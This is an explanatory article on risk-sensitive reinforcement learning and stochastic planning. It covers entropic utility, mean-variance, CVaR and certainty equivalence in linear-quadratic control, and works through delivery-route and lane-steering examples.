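# Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning with stochastic planning

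## Returns, policies and planning with a model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a controller learns by trial and error, adjusting its actions to collect more of a numerical reward. Most methods aim for the highest average result. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning also considers how widely the results vary, so an engineer can choose a cautious or a risk-seeking controller. Stochastic planning provides the necessary information about this variation by evaluating actions across many possible futures, weighted by their probabilities.

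### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). Rigter (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, lists its parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor. For a delivery vehicle, the state might include position, speed and battery charge, and the actions might be steering and throttle commands. At each step, the controller observes the current state s and picks an action a. It receives a reward R(s, a), and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities are assumed to depend only on the current state and action.

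A policy is a rule for picking actions from states. The return is the total reward that the controller collects in one run, with costs counted as negative reward. In long or endless tasks researchers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return becomes

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. Because the transitions are random, the same policy can earn different returns on two runs from the same starting state. Each policy therefore has a return distribution: the possible returns, with their probabilities. To choose which feature of that distribution the controller should maximise is to choose an attitude to risk.

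### Learning from simulated runs

In planning, the planner is given a model of the environment and uses it to compute a policy, whereas in reinforcement learning the controller has no model at the start and has to learn from samples of interaction. This difference matters less in practice. Reinforcement learning needs a lot of exploration, which is expensive or dangerous with a real vehicle, so, as Rigter observes, it usually needs a simulator, which is itself a model. Model-based reinforcement learning also fits a model to recorded experience.

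In each simulated training run, the simulator starts in some state, the policy picks an action, and the simulator draws a next state and a reward at random from the model's probabilities. This repeats until the run ends, and the program adds up the rewards to get the return. After many such runs, the learning algorithm shifts the policy towards the actions that led to better returns. A policy trained this way is a product of stochastic planning, even though it may only look up an action for the current state at run time, because the planning took place during training.

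Other controllers plan while they operate, and their plans can take several forms. An open-loop plan is a sequence of actions fixed in advance, such as the next ten seconds of steering commands. A closed-loop policy chooses each action from the state actually reached, so it can brake if the road turns out to be icy. In model predictive control (MPC), which lies between the two, the controller plans a short way ahead, takes the first action, then plans again from the resulting state. An early example in AI is a 1989 planner by Kanazawa and Dean, which Koenig and Simmons (1993) describe in *Utility-Based Planning*. It finds the best plan for the next n steps, executes the first action and repeats. A small n reduces the computation needed for each decision, but the planner ignores whatever lies beyond the horizon.

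The futures that a planner samples can differ for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the world that remains even with a perfect model, such as a gust of wind. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about which model is right, which more data can reduce. Radic Webster and Flach (2021), in *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning*, addressed epistemic uncertainty. They trained several models of the same environment, ran candidate action sequences (open-loop plans) through them, and penalised sequences for which the predicted states varied widely. The controller stayed in familiar parts of the environment and collected less reward.

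### Why the mean, and what it leaves out

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return: the average over all possible runs, each weighted by its probability. Much of the reason is computational. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so a planner can compress everything that might happen after a state s into one number, its value V(s). The values satisfy the Bellman equation,

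V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Rewards already collected do not appear in it. They would add the same amount to every option and so could not change which option is best.

Most other objectives lose this convenience, as a small example from Koenig and Simmons shows. An agent minimises the average square root of its total cost, which makes it mildly risk-seeking. It must choose between a sure cost of 0.48 and a coin flip between costs of 0.10 and 1.00. The coin flip is better if the agent has already incurred a cost of 0.10, but the sure cost is better if it has incurred 1.00. Because the best choice depends on past cost even when the options are the same, the planner must keep track of that cost as well as the state. In the worst case, the work grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

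Repetition also gives a substantive reason to use the mean. Over many independent runs, the average return settles near the expected return, so an operator who cares only about the final total can ignore the variation between runs. To see how far this argument applies, suppose a vehicle must make a delivery by one of three routes, with the following illustrative returns.

| Route | Possible returns | Mean | Variance |
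|---|---|---|---|
| Short | +10 with probability 0.9; −20 with probability 0.1 | 7 | 81 |
| Long | +5 for certain | 5 | 0 |
| Gamble | +30 with probability 0.2; 0 otherwise | 6 | 144 |

This MDP has one state and three actions, and the run ends after one action. The short route's mean return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.9 × (10 − 7)² + 0.1 × (−20 − 7)² = 81. A controller that maximises the expected return always takes the short route.

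The short route is plainly the right choice for a company that makes a thousand independent deliveries. It earns about 7,000 in total, give or take a few hundred, while the long route earns exactly 5,000. But a single trip on the short route returns either +10 or −20, never the average of 7, and the −20 could be a collision. Over ten trips, the chance of at least one −20 is about 65%. If a collision takes the vehicle off the road for good, there are no later trips to average over, so repetition no longer justifies choosing the short route.

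Expected return can also be a poor criterion when no disaster is involved. Koenig and Simmons imagine an agent that enters a lottery every month for its food, which spoils within thirty days. However often the agent plays, its average winnings are of little use to it, because food won in a good month spoils before it can carry the agent through a bad one.

People's choices generally depend on more than the mean outcome. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) compares a 5% chance of 1,000 with a certain 50. Both have the same mean, but most people take the certain 50. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search* (Prashanth and Fu, 2022) gives the example of a commuter with an early meeting who takes a slower road because it rarely has huge delays.

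Risk-sensitive planning also covers cases where an agent should seek risk. Koenig and Simmons consider a robot that enters a timed contest but is not much faster than its rivals, and may be slightly slower. Its designer wants to win and does not care whether a losing robot comes second or last, so the robot should take chances. In the delivery example, the gamble is the only sensible choice for an operator who needs a return of at least 20, although its mean and most likely return are both lower than the short route's.

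Penalising bad outcomes more heavily may not make a controller cautious if it still maximises the mean. Raising the short route's penalty from −20 to −50 lowers its mean to 4, so the controller abandons it. But the controller then chooses the gamble, which has the largest variance of the three routes, because its mean of 6 still beats the certain 5. No penalty on the short route alone will make the controller choose the long one. The designer would also have to alter the gamble's rewards, and then those of any other route that turned up. Rigter argues more generally that reward functions are already hard to design, and that extra penalties make it difficult to tell what the algorithm is ultimately optimising. The alternative is to leave the rewards alone and change the rule that turns a return distribution into a single score. Researchers call this rule a risk measure.

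Naskar, Vivek and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning*, show how risk aversion changes a learned policy. They use a toy grid of 4 by 12 cells with a cliff along one edge. In every run, each step has a reward of −1 and a fall has a reward of −30. The agent slips 2% of the time in the row beside the cliff, 80% of the time in the middle row and never in the top row. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the mean return of each action in each state, favoured the short path along the edge. Two risk-averse algorithms, with their aversion set high, favoured paths farther away. With aversion set close to zero, one of the two behaved much like Q-learning.

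### Origins

Work on risk in sequential decisions began in operations research, well before reinforcement learning was a field. In *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, Howard and Matheson (1972) maximised the "certain equivalent" of the reward, which is the guaranteed amount that the decision maker values as highly as the uncertain reward. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz report that researchers consider this the first work in the field, and trace the name "risk-sensitive Markov decision process" to it.

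Howard and Matheson used an exponential utility, which passes the return through an exponential function before averaging. The choice was practical because adding 3 to every possible return also adds 3 to the certain equivalent, so rewards already collected don't affect the comparison, just as with the mean. This avoids the problem with the square-root agent. Apart from the plain mean, exponentials are the only utilities with this property, which largely explains why they have dominated the field since. Howard and Matheson gave one procedure for processes of finite length and another for endless ones. The second alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.

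Two decades later Koenig and Simmons brought the idea into AI planning. They complained that researchers there had largely ignored risk attitudes and equated decision-theoretic planning with maximising the mean. They showed how to translate a risk-sensitive planning problem into one an ordinary planner can solve. For example, suppose an agent's utility doubles with every minute saved, and a one-minute action succeeds with probability 0.1 and fails with probability 0.9. The translation halves both probabilities, to 0.05 and 0.45, assigns the missing 0.5 to a dead end worth nothing, and no longer counts the minute the action takes. A planner that maximises the probability of reaching the goal in this altered problem will find the best plan for the risk-seeking agent in the original one. For risk-averse agents the altered "probabilities" can add up to more than one, so the method needs extra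 care.

They tried it on a simulated block-stacking task in which painting a block took three minutes and always worked, while stacking one took a minute and failed nine times in ten. A risk-neutral agent chose a plan that always took six minutes. An extremely risk-seeking agent chose a plan that averaged 21 minutes but could finish in three with luck.

Both of these approaches assumed a known model. In *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Neuneier and Mihatsch (1998) wanted an algorithm that could learn from experience alone. They thought exponential utility was unsuitable for this, so they modified Q-learning instead. At each step, Q-learning moves its estimate by a fraction of the difference between what just happened and what it had predicted. Neuneier and Mihatsch multiplied this difference by 1 + κ when the outcome was worse than predicted and by 1 − κ when it was better, with κ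 between −1 and 1. Setting κ to 0 gives ordinary Q-learning. Positive values make the policy more cautious, and as κ nears 1 it approaches a policy that considers only the worst case. Negative values make it risk-seeking.

Neuneier and Mihatsch trained an investor on an artificial stock whose price tended to rise but became more likely to crash the higher it went. With a larger κ, the investor bought in fewer situations, and the worst-case policy never bought. They then simulated 10,000 runs from a risky starting point for each of κ = 0, 0.2 and 0.4. Higher values reduced losses with no significant difference in gains. This result is attractive, but the price in this market indicated how likely a crash was. In 2002 Mihatsch and Neuneier extended the method to other reinforcement learning algorithms.

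Prashanth and Fu describe reinforcement learning as the work of computer scientists, and risk-sensitive MDPs as the work of control theorists, operations researchers and researchers in mathematical finance. They describe research combining the two as more recent. According to Naskar and colleagues, the first learning algorithms proven to converge for exponential utility with discounted rewards came only in 2026, from Thoppe and colleagues. These algorithms optimise a more tractable substitute for the original objective, and the best policy under the substitute may not be the best under the original.

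## Why a deterministic plan cannot express a risk preference

A deterministic planner chooses actions against one predicted future, such as the mean or the most likely one. This is cheap, because each candidate plan needs only one simulated run. But with only one future per plan, a risk setting such as β has nothing to act on. The argument has two premises:

1. A deterministic model gives each plan exactly one return.
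2. A risk measure applied to a certain return gives that return back.

Every plan therefore gets the same score at every risk setting, and the ranking of the plans never changes.

The first premise is true by the definition of "deterministic". The second holds for the usual risk measures. If a plan is certain to return c, its entropic utility is (1/β) log E[exp(βc)] = (1/β) × βc = c, whatever the value of β. CVaR averages the worst fraction α of outcomes, so it also equals c when every outcome is c. *RAPTOR* (Patton, Gimelfarb and colleagues, 2021) approximates entropic utility for small β as the mean return plus β/2 times the variance. A certain return has zero variance, so β has no effect.

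For the three delivery routes in the previous section, a deterministic planner has one of the first two columns of numbers, while a stochastic planner can compute either of the last two.

| Route | Most likely return | Mean return | Entropic utility, β = −0.1 | Entropic utility, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 7 | −0.7 | 9.0 |
| Long | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Gamble | 0 | 6 | 2.1 | 15.7 |

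Both forecasts favour the short route, and changing β does not alter either column. The stochastic planner takes the long route at β = −0.1 and the risky short route at β = 0.1. The mean forecast includes the possible −20 but averages it with the +10s to get 7, and no later step can recover the −20 from that average.

A random simulator doesn't help if the planner draws only one run per plan. If that run returns r, the planner's estimate of the entropic utility is (1/β) log exp(βr) = r for any nonzero β, so the planner needs several runs of the same plan. Patton and colleagues started from BackpropPlan, which improves a sequence of actions by following gradients through a deterministic model. They had to extend it to random transitions before they could give it a risk setting.

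### When ignoring the noise costs nothing

Deterministic planning can still be a sound choice for a controller that maximises the mean, and in one important class of problems it loses nothing. In these problems the dynamics are linear, so the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the action, plus noise. The noise is additive, which means it shifts the next state by a random amount that does not depend on the state or the action. The cost is quadratic, so it grows with the square of the error and of the effort. Control theorists call this problem the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). Its solution is a feedback rule that measures how far the state is from the target, multiplies by a fixed number called the gain, and pushes back by that amount.

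Herbert Simon in 1956 and Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, showed that the best rule for such a problem is the one a planner would find by pretending there was no uncertainty. This property is called certainty equivalence, and is distinct from Howard and Matheson's "certain equivalent". Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*, describe it as allowing a planner to first optimise as if the future were known, then replace the unknown values with forecasts. Noise worsens the controller's performance but does not change the best rule.

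QuantEcon's online lecture *Certainty Equivalence* includes a numerical check on a system whose next state is 0.9 times the current one, plus the action, plus noise. The code solves the problem at 80 noise levels, with standard deviations from 0 to 3. The gain is the same every time (about 0.52), while the expected cost rises with the variance of the noise.

Outside this class, even a risk-neutral controller can do badly by planning on the mean. The course notes *Certainty equivalence* give an example in which the controller must choose −1 or +1 before a random number is drawn. The number is −1 with probability 1 − ε and 1/ε − 1 otherwise, and the controller wants to minimize the expected distance between its choice and the number. Choosing −1 gives an expected distance of 1. The mean of the random number is 0, which is equally far from both choices, so a planner that uses the mean may well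 choose +1. Its expected distance is then 3 − 4ε, which is nearly three times as large when ε is small.

Engineers often plan on a single forecast anyway. In *Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control*, Moehle (2021) describes ordinary MPC as the use of certainty equivalence on problems where no one has justified it, but says that MPC typically works very well in practice.

### How risk sensitivity brings the noise back

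Certainty equivalence in this form is a result about minimising the mean cost. Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, kept the linear dynamics and the quadratic cost but minimised the expected value of an exponential of the cost. The best controller was still linear, but its gain depended on the covariance of the noise, so an engineer could no longer ignore the noise when calculating it.

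A one-step problem is enough to show why. A vehicle is at distance x from the centre of its lane. The controller applies a correction u, then a gust of wind w moves the vehicle, so the next state is x + u + w. The gust is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance σ². The cost is (x + u + w)² + u², the squared error after the gust plus the squared effort, and the return is minus this cost.

For a risk-neutral controller, the expected cost is

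(x + u)² + σ² + u².

The controller cannot change the σ² term, so the best correction is u = −x/2, a gain of 1/2, whether the day is calm or windy.

For a risk-sensitive controller, the effort u² is certain, so it passes through the entropic utility unchanged. What remains is the average of exp(−β(x + u + w)²) over the possible gusts. The standard integral for a normal distribution gives

E[exp(−β(x + u + w)²)] = √q × exp(−βq(x + u)²), where q = 1/(1 + 2βσ²),

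as long as 1 + 2βσ² is positive. Taking the logarithm and dividing by β gives the entropic utility of the correction u:

−q(x + u)² − u² + (log q)/(2β).

The last term doesn't depend on u. The rest is the original problem with the noise removed and the weight on the error changed from 1 to q. Setting the derivative to zero gives q(x + u) + u = 0, so u = −[q/(1 + q)]x, and the gain is q/(1 + q).

The table shows the results for σ² = 1, with a vehicle that starts at x = 3.

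| β | q | Gain | Correction u | Mean cost | Variance of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 (risk-averse) | 2 | 2/3 | −2 | 6 | 6 |
| 0 (risk-neutral) | 1 | 1/2 | −1.5 | 5.5 | 11 |
| 0.5 (risk-seeking) | 1/2 | 1/3 | −1 | 6 | 18 |

The risk-averse and risk-seeking controllers both raise the average cost by 0.5. The risk-averse controller nearly halves the variance, while the risk-seeking controller widens the spread, which makes a very low cost more likely.

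If σ² = 0, then q = 1 and the gain is 1/2 at every β. A planner that replaces the gust with its forecast value of zero solves this noiseless problem, so changing β does not change its steering.

With σ² = 1, the problem has no finite solution when β is −0.5 or below. The exponential penalty on large errors then grows at least as fast as their probability falls under the normal distribution, so the average penalty is infinite whatever correction the controller makes. Moehle calls this "neurotic breakdown". The limit also depends on the noise, and with σ² = 4 it is β = −0.125. *Regret Bounds for Episodic Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) notes that too much risk aversion also makes the cost infinite under every policy in problems with many steps. Jang (2026), in *On the Invariance of Risk-Sensitive LQR Gain Under Input Randomization*, observes that the best gain always exists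 for risk-seeking controllers.

The one-step formula extends to larger problems. In the example, 1/q = 1 + 2βσ², so the noise shifts the reciprocal of the weight. *Advancing Trajectory Optimization with Approximate Inference* (2021) gives the same relation for matrices, adding the noise covariance times the risk parameter to the inverse of the value function's weight matrix and then inverting the result. Jang points out that engineers must therefore recompute the gain whenever the noise statistics change, which has discouraged them from using the method.

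Jang also found an exception among controllers that deliberately add noise to their commands, for example to detect an attacker who replays old sensor readings. If the cost includes the noisy command that the controller sends, the noise raises the cost but does not change the best gain.

The effect also occurs with objectives that are not exponential. *Risk-Aware LQR with Temporally Coupled States* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) penalises how much the squared error differs from its prediction one step earlier. In one dimension, with an error weight of 1 and a risk penalty λ, this raises the weight to 1 + 4λσ², where σ² is the noise variance. The noise does not have to be normally distributed. Without noise, the weight stays at 1 whatever the value of λ.

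### Caution can mean acting harder

In the steering example, the risk-averse controller makes the largest correction. The squared error, (x + u + w)², contains the term 2(x + u)w, so a gust w changes it more when the vehicle is farther from the centre. The controller therefore uses more effort, which has a known penalty, to reduce an error whose penalty is uncertain.

Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert (2010), in *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Feedback Control Accounts for Sensorimotor Behavior under Uncertainty*, looked for this pattern in people. In one-second trials, six participants steered a virtual ball towards the centre of a target line while random forces pushed it sideways. They received penalty points for the squared miss distance and for the control they applied, and the experimenters told them to keep their average total low. The experiment used two noise levels and two penalty rates for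 control. A risk-neutral controller would respond to a given ball position in the same way at both noise levels, while a risk-averse one would push harder when the noise was high.

When the penalty for control was low, five of the six participants responded significantly more strongly to the ball's position under high noise, and when the penalty was high, four did. The researchers found no significant change in how anyone responded to the ball's velocity, though their model predicted a smaller change there. None of the other explanations they tested, including incomplete adaptation to the controls and delays in the participants' reactions, accounted for the results.

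The experiment had only six participants, and its conclusion assumes that they cared about points as the scoring rule intended. Someone who minded large misses more than the rule penalised them might have behaved similarly while minimising an average. Still, the experiment is a fair illustration of the theory, and it suggests that how gently a controller moves is an unreliable measure of its caution.

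A cautious policy can be forceful, gentle or slow, depending on the task and where the noise enters. The gust in the example is equally strong whatever the controller does. If pushing harder made the outcome less predictable, as it does when people move their own limbs, forceful action would itself add risk. Nagengast and colleagues adjusted their controls to keep this kind of noise small, and they note that it changes the best policy even for a risk-neutral controller. On the delivery routes, caution means a longer trip.

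### Can a deterministic planner be made careful?

A deterministic planner has no setting of its own that trades good outcomes against bad ones according to how likely they are. It can still behave safely, and engineers routinely make such planners careful, but the usual techniques either don't make this trade-off or bring in the probabilities from outside the planner.

Penalties near hazards can imitate risk aversion, but only at a fixed noise level. In the steering example, an engineer could raise the weight on the error from 1 to 2 and get a gain of 2/3, the same gain the risk-averse controller uses at β = −0.25 and σ² = 1. The two behave identically as long as σ² stays at 1. The risk-averse controller's gain falls to 1/2 if the wind stops and rises to 4/5 if σ² rises to 1.5, while the penalised planner keeps using 2/3 until someone retunes it.

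The same thing happens on the delivery routes. Subtracting 7.7 from the short route's mean return and 3.9 from the gamble's reproduces the scores for β = −0.1. If road repairs then cut the chance of a collision from 10% to 0.1%, the short route's entropic utility rises to 9.8, and a risk-averse stochastic planner switches to it. The deterministic planner's mean forecast rises to 9.97, but it still subtracts the old penalty of 7.7, so it scores the short route at about 2.3 and keeps taking the long route. The correct penalty is now about 0.2, but calculating it requires the probabilities.

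Safety margins have a similar weakness. Suppose a vehicle's forecast position must stay at least a metre from a cliff edge. If its sideways error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of half a metre, a vehicle forecast to be at that distance has about a 2% chance of being over the edge. If the standard deviation doubles, the chance rises to about 16%, but the plan stays the same. A generous margin is enough for many machines, but the risk at a given distance depends on facts the planner doesn't have.

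An engineer can do better by tightening the constraint in proportion to the noise, such as by requiring two standard deviations of clearance. This holds the chance of crossing the edge at about 2% in either case, but the engineer had to use a distribution of outcomes to set the constraint before planning began. The constraint is also a limit rather than a preference, because clearance beyond the required amount doesn't improve a plan's score, and a plan with a 3% chance of crossing is rejected even if its reward is much larger. The limit is equally strict whether the drop is ten centimetres or a hundred metres, unless the engineer sets a different one for each.

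A controller that replans after every gust responds to where the vehicle actually is, so forecast errors don't accumulate. This is a large advantage over following an open-loop plan, but each new plan still comes from a single forecast. In the steering example, a one-step planner keeps using a gain of 1/2 however strong the wind is. Replanning also comes too late when the bad outcome is irreversible. The vehicle on the short route can't choose again after the collision, and with a forecast of either 10 or 7, it had no reason to choose differently beforehand.

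A more serious challenge to the argument is that an engineer can change how a deterministic planner treats risk by changing its forecast. On the delivery routes, the worst-case returns are −20, 5 and 0, so a planner that uses them picks the long route. The best-case returns are 10, 5 and 30, so a planner that uses those picks the gamble. But worst-case returns don't account for probability, so the planner would avoid the short route even if the chance of a collision were one in a million.

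Control theorists found a way to fix this in linear-quadratic problems. Whittle (1981), in *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control*, showed that a modified version of certainty equivalence still holds. Moehle explains it as a game against an imaginary opponent who picks the noise. The opponent is hostile if the planner is risk-averse and helpful if the planner is risk-seeking, but in both cases the game penalizes the opponent for choosing implausible values.

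With β = −0.25, σ² = 1 and x = 3, the opponent's best choice is a gust of +1. A deterministic planner that treats this gust as certain minimises (3 + u + 1)² + u² and chooses u = −2, which is exactly the risk-averse correction. A single forecast can therefore produce the right action, but each situation needs a different forecast. From x = 6 the gust must be +2, and from x = −3 it must be −1. At β = 0.5 and x = 3 it must be −1, a favourable gust towards the centre. With no noise it must be 0.

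This is consistent with the argument at the start of the section, in which the forecast stayed fixed while the risk setting changed. Here the choice of forecast expresses the risk preference. Making that choice requires both β and the distribution of the noise, so an engineer who makes it is already doing part of a stochastic planner's work.

The trick is also exact only for linear dynamics, quadratic costs and normally distributed noise. Moehle extended it heuristically to other convex costs and other noise distributions. Finding the pessimistic forecast is then a hard optimisation problem, which the extended method solves approximately. In a simulation of a battery supplying an uncertain demand for power, this method reduced the risk of a very bad outcome compared with ordinary MPC and barely changed the average cost.

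## Measures of risk and the parameter that sets them

Three common risk measures are entropic utility, its mean-variance approximation and conditional value at risk (CVaR). Each has a single parameter that sets how cautious the controller is. With suitable settings, all three make a planner take the long delivery route. But their parameters mean different things, and the measures can give very different results when the stakes change.

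### Entropic utility

The entropic utility of a return X is

U(X) = (1/β) log E[exp(βX)].

To score the short route at β = −0.1, the planner replaces the return of 10 with exp(−1) = 0.368 and the return of −20 with exp(2) = 7.389. The average is 0.9 × 0.368 + 0.1 × 7.389 = 1.070. Taking the logarithm and dividing by −0.1 gives −0.68. The collision has a probability of only 10% but contributes 69% of the average, so the score is far below the mean return of 7. When β is positive, the exponential magnifies the high returns instead.

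The logarithm and the division convert the result back into units of reward, so the score is Howard and Matheson's certain equivalent, a guaranteed return of equal value. As β approaches zero, the score approaches the mean return. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) also gives the score's limits as the worst possible return when β goes to minus infinity and the best possible return when β goes to plus infinity.

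The product βX must be a pure number, so β is measured per unit of reward. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), which trains AI models to be cautious with money and other resources, sets a target of β = −0.01 per dollar. At that value, a coin flip between $100 and nothing is worth about $38, so the agent should prefer a sure $40. A 75% chance of $600 is worth about $138, so the agent should still prefer it to a sure $5. Exponential utility also has a ceiling, so at this β a 75% chance of any prize, however large, is worth less than $139.

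The long route always scores 5. The short route matches it when

0.9 exp(10β) + 0.1 exp(−20β) = exp(5β).

This holds trivially at β = 0, where every exponential is 1, and otherwise only at about β = −0.037. By the same method, the best choice switches from the short route to the gamble at about β = 0.021. The long route is best below −0.037, the short route between −0.037 and 0.021, and the gamble above 0.021.

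### The mean-variance approximation

Expanding entropic utility in powers of β gives

U(X) = mean + (β/2) × variance + (β²/6) × third central moment + …

The third central moment is the average cubed deviation from the mean. It is negative when the rare outcomes are bad and positive when they are good. The mean-variance approximation drops this term and all higher-order terms. As *RASR* (2022) notes, the approximation is exact when returns are normally distributed. Otherwise it is reliable only for small β.

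For the delivery routes, the approximate scores are 7 + 40.5β for the short route, 5 for the long route and 6 + 72β for the gamble. The switch from long to short moves to β = −0.049, and the switch from short to gamble to β = 0.032.

The first gap arises because the short route's distribution is lopsided, with a collision 27 below the mean and a safe trip only 3 above it. At β = −0.037, the mean and variance terms give the short route a score of 5.5, so it still ranks higher under the approximation. The third term subtracts 0.44 and the later ones about 0.06, which brings the exact score down to 5. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz note more generally that the exponential depends on every moment of the return, whereas variance is only the second. The other gap also comes from a lopsided distribution, but the gamble's rare outcome is good, so the approximation understates the gamble's appeal to a risk-seeking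 controller.

Variance also penalises unexpectedly high returns. At β = −0.1, the gamble's approximate score is 6 − 7.2 = −1.2, although its return is never below 0. A controller using this formula would choose a guaranteed return of 0 over the gamble. Doubling the prize from 30 to 60 lowers the score further, to −16.8, while the exact entropic utility rises slightly, from 2.1 to 2.2.

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, give a similar example with costs. Across four equally likely conditions, one controller has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The mean plus the variance is 3.75 for the first controller and 3.44 for the second, so a robot that minimises this sum picks the second, even though its cost is higher in the first condition and the same in the other three.

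Raising a return cannot lower the score as long as no return exceeds the mean by more than a certain limit. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz give this limit as 1 for β = −1, and for other negative values of β it is 1/|β|. The gamble's prize is 24 above its mean, so raising the prize starts to lower the gamble's score once β falls below −1/24, or about −0.042.

Patton and colleagues used the approximation partly because computing exp(βX) can overflow a computer's number format. But a program can avoid this without changing the result, by subtracting a constant from all the returns before taking exponentials and adding it back to the final score. A better reason to use the approximation is that the mean and variance are simple to estimate from samples.

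### Conditional value at risk

CVaR at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Because α is a fraction, it has no units. At α = 0.5, the worst half of the short route's outcomes consists of the 10% that are collisions and another 40% that are safe trips, so the CVaR is (0.1 × −20 + 0.4 × 10)/0.5 = 4.

An equivalent formula is often easier to use:

CVaR = the largest value, over all cut-offs η, of η − E[max(η − X, 0)]/α.

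The expectation is the average amount by which the return falls short of the cut-off, and 1/α is the weight on that shortfall. For the short route, the best cut-off is 10 whenever α is at least 0.1. A collision has probability 0.1 and falls 30 short of this cut-off, so the average shortfall is 3 and the route's score is 10 − 3/α. Below α = 0.1, the worst fraction α of outcomes are all collisions, so the score stays at −20. The gamble's score is 0 up to α = 0.8 and 30 − 24/α above that.

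| α | Short | Long | Gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −20 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 6.7 | 5 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 6 |

The long route has the best CVaR for α below 0.6 and the short route for α above it, while the gamble is not the best choice at any α. At the least cautious setting, α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean, so in its usual form it cannot express a preference for risk.

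CVaR also does not depend on the size of returns above its cut-off. Doubling the gamble's prize lowered the mean-variance score and slightly raised the entropic utility, but it leaves CVaR at 0 for every α up to 0.8. At those levels, a controller that maximizes CVaR could choose either the gamble or a guaranteed 0, even though the gamble never returns less than 0 and can return more.

An upper-tail version of CVaR averages the best outcomes instead of the worst. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) calls it optimistic CVaR. If τ is the fraction of outcomes averaged, the gamble is worth 30 up to τ = 0.2 and 6/τ after that, while the short route is worth 10 up to τ = 0.9, so the gamble is worth more below τ = 0.6. Covering the whole range from cautious to risk-seeking requires switching between the two CVaR formulas, whereas entropic utility covers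 it with one.

The paper recommends seeking risk in scientific discovery, such as the search for matrix multiplication algorithms, where an occasional exceptional result is worth more than a good average. *Steering the Fidelity in State Preparation on Noisy Bosonic Systems* (2026) uses a positive β for preparing quantum states. Risk-seeking is easiest to defend in settings like these, if a failed attempt does little harm and someone can recognise a success and keep it.

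### Which properties each measure keeps

Researchers compare risk measures using a list of properties that came largely from finance. For returns, four of them are:

- **Monotonicity:** if one plan returns at least as much as another in every circumstance, its score is at least as high.
- **Translation invariance:** adding a certain amount to every return adds the same amount to the score.
- **Positive homogeneity:** multiplying every return by a positive number multiplies the score by that number.
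- **Superadditivity:** two plans carried out together score at least as much as the sum of their separate scores, so spreading risk never counts against them.

A measure with all four is "coherent". The table covers the cautious settings, with β below 0 and α below 1.

| Property | Entropic utility | Mean-variance | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Yes | No | Yes |
| Translation invariance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
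| Positive homogeneity | No | No | Yes |
| Superadditivity | No | No | Yes |
| Coherent | No | No | Yes |

Majumdar and Pavone say that mean-variance lacks translation invariance. This appears to be a slip, since adding a constant raises the mean by that constant and leaves the variance unchanged.

Two vehicles on the short route illustrate superadditivity. At α = 0.1, each vehicle alone has a CVaR of −20. The pair has a CVaR of −40 if their collisions always happen together, but −13 if the collisions are independent, because the probability that both vehicles have a collision is then only 1%.

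Entropic utility is also higher for the independent pair. At β = −0.1 it is −1.4 for that pair, exactly the sum of the separate utilities, and −17.2 for the linked pair. The linked pair breaks superadditivity because its utility is far below the sum. This is not obviously a defect, since an operator might well think losing two vehicles at once is more than twice as bad as losing one.

Majumdar and Pavone argue that robots should use coherent risk measures with some further properties, a class that includes CVaR. To explain why, they imagine a Robot Certification Agency that makes owners deposit enough money to cover a robot's possible costs. They acknowledge that the case for diversification is weaker in low-level control. For example, a humanoid robot may be penalized for leaning and for looking away from its target, but it can't separate the tasks of staying upright and watching the target.

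Monotonicity is much harder to give up, because a controller without it may choose a plan that is worse in every outcome. Mean-variance is not monotone, which is a strong reason to treat it only as an approximation for small β.

### Rescaling the rewards

Multiplying all the rewards by ten can change which route a controller takes. With β = −0.02, the controller originally takes the short route, which scores 6.0 against 5 for the long one. After the rewards are multiplied, the short route scores −86 and the long route scores 50, so the controller takes the long one. Entropic utility depends on the product of β and the return, so multiplying the rewards by ten affects the ranking in the same way as multiplying β by ten. Dividing β by ten restores the original choice. The switching values of β also shrink by a factor of ten, to −0.0037 and 0.0021.

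Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies CVaR by ten and leaves the switch at α = 0.6. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (2024) criticises entropic utility for depending on the scale of rewards. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, agree that this causes trouble, especially in finance, where amounts come in different currencies. They add that researchers typically normalise rewards in Markov decision processes, which reduces the problem.

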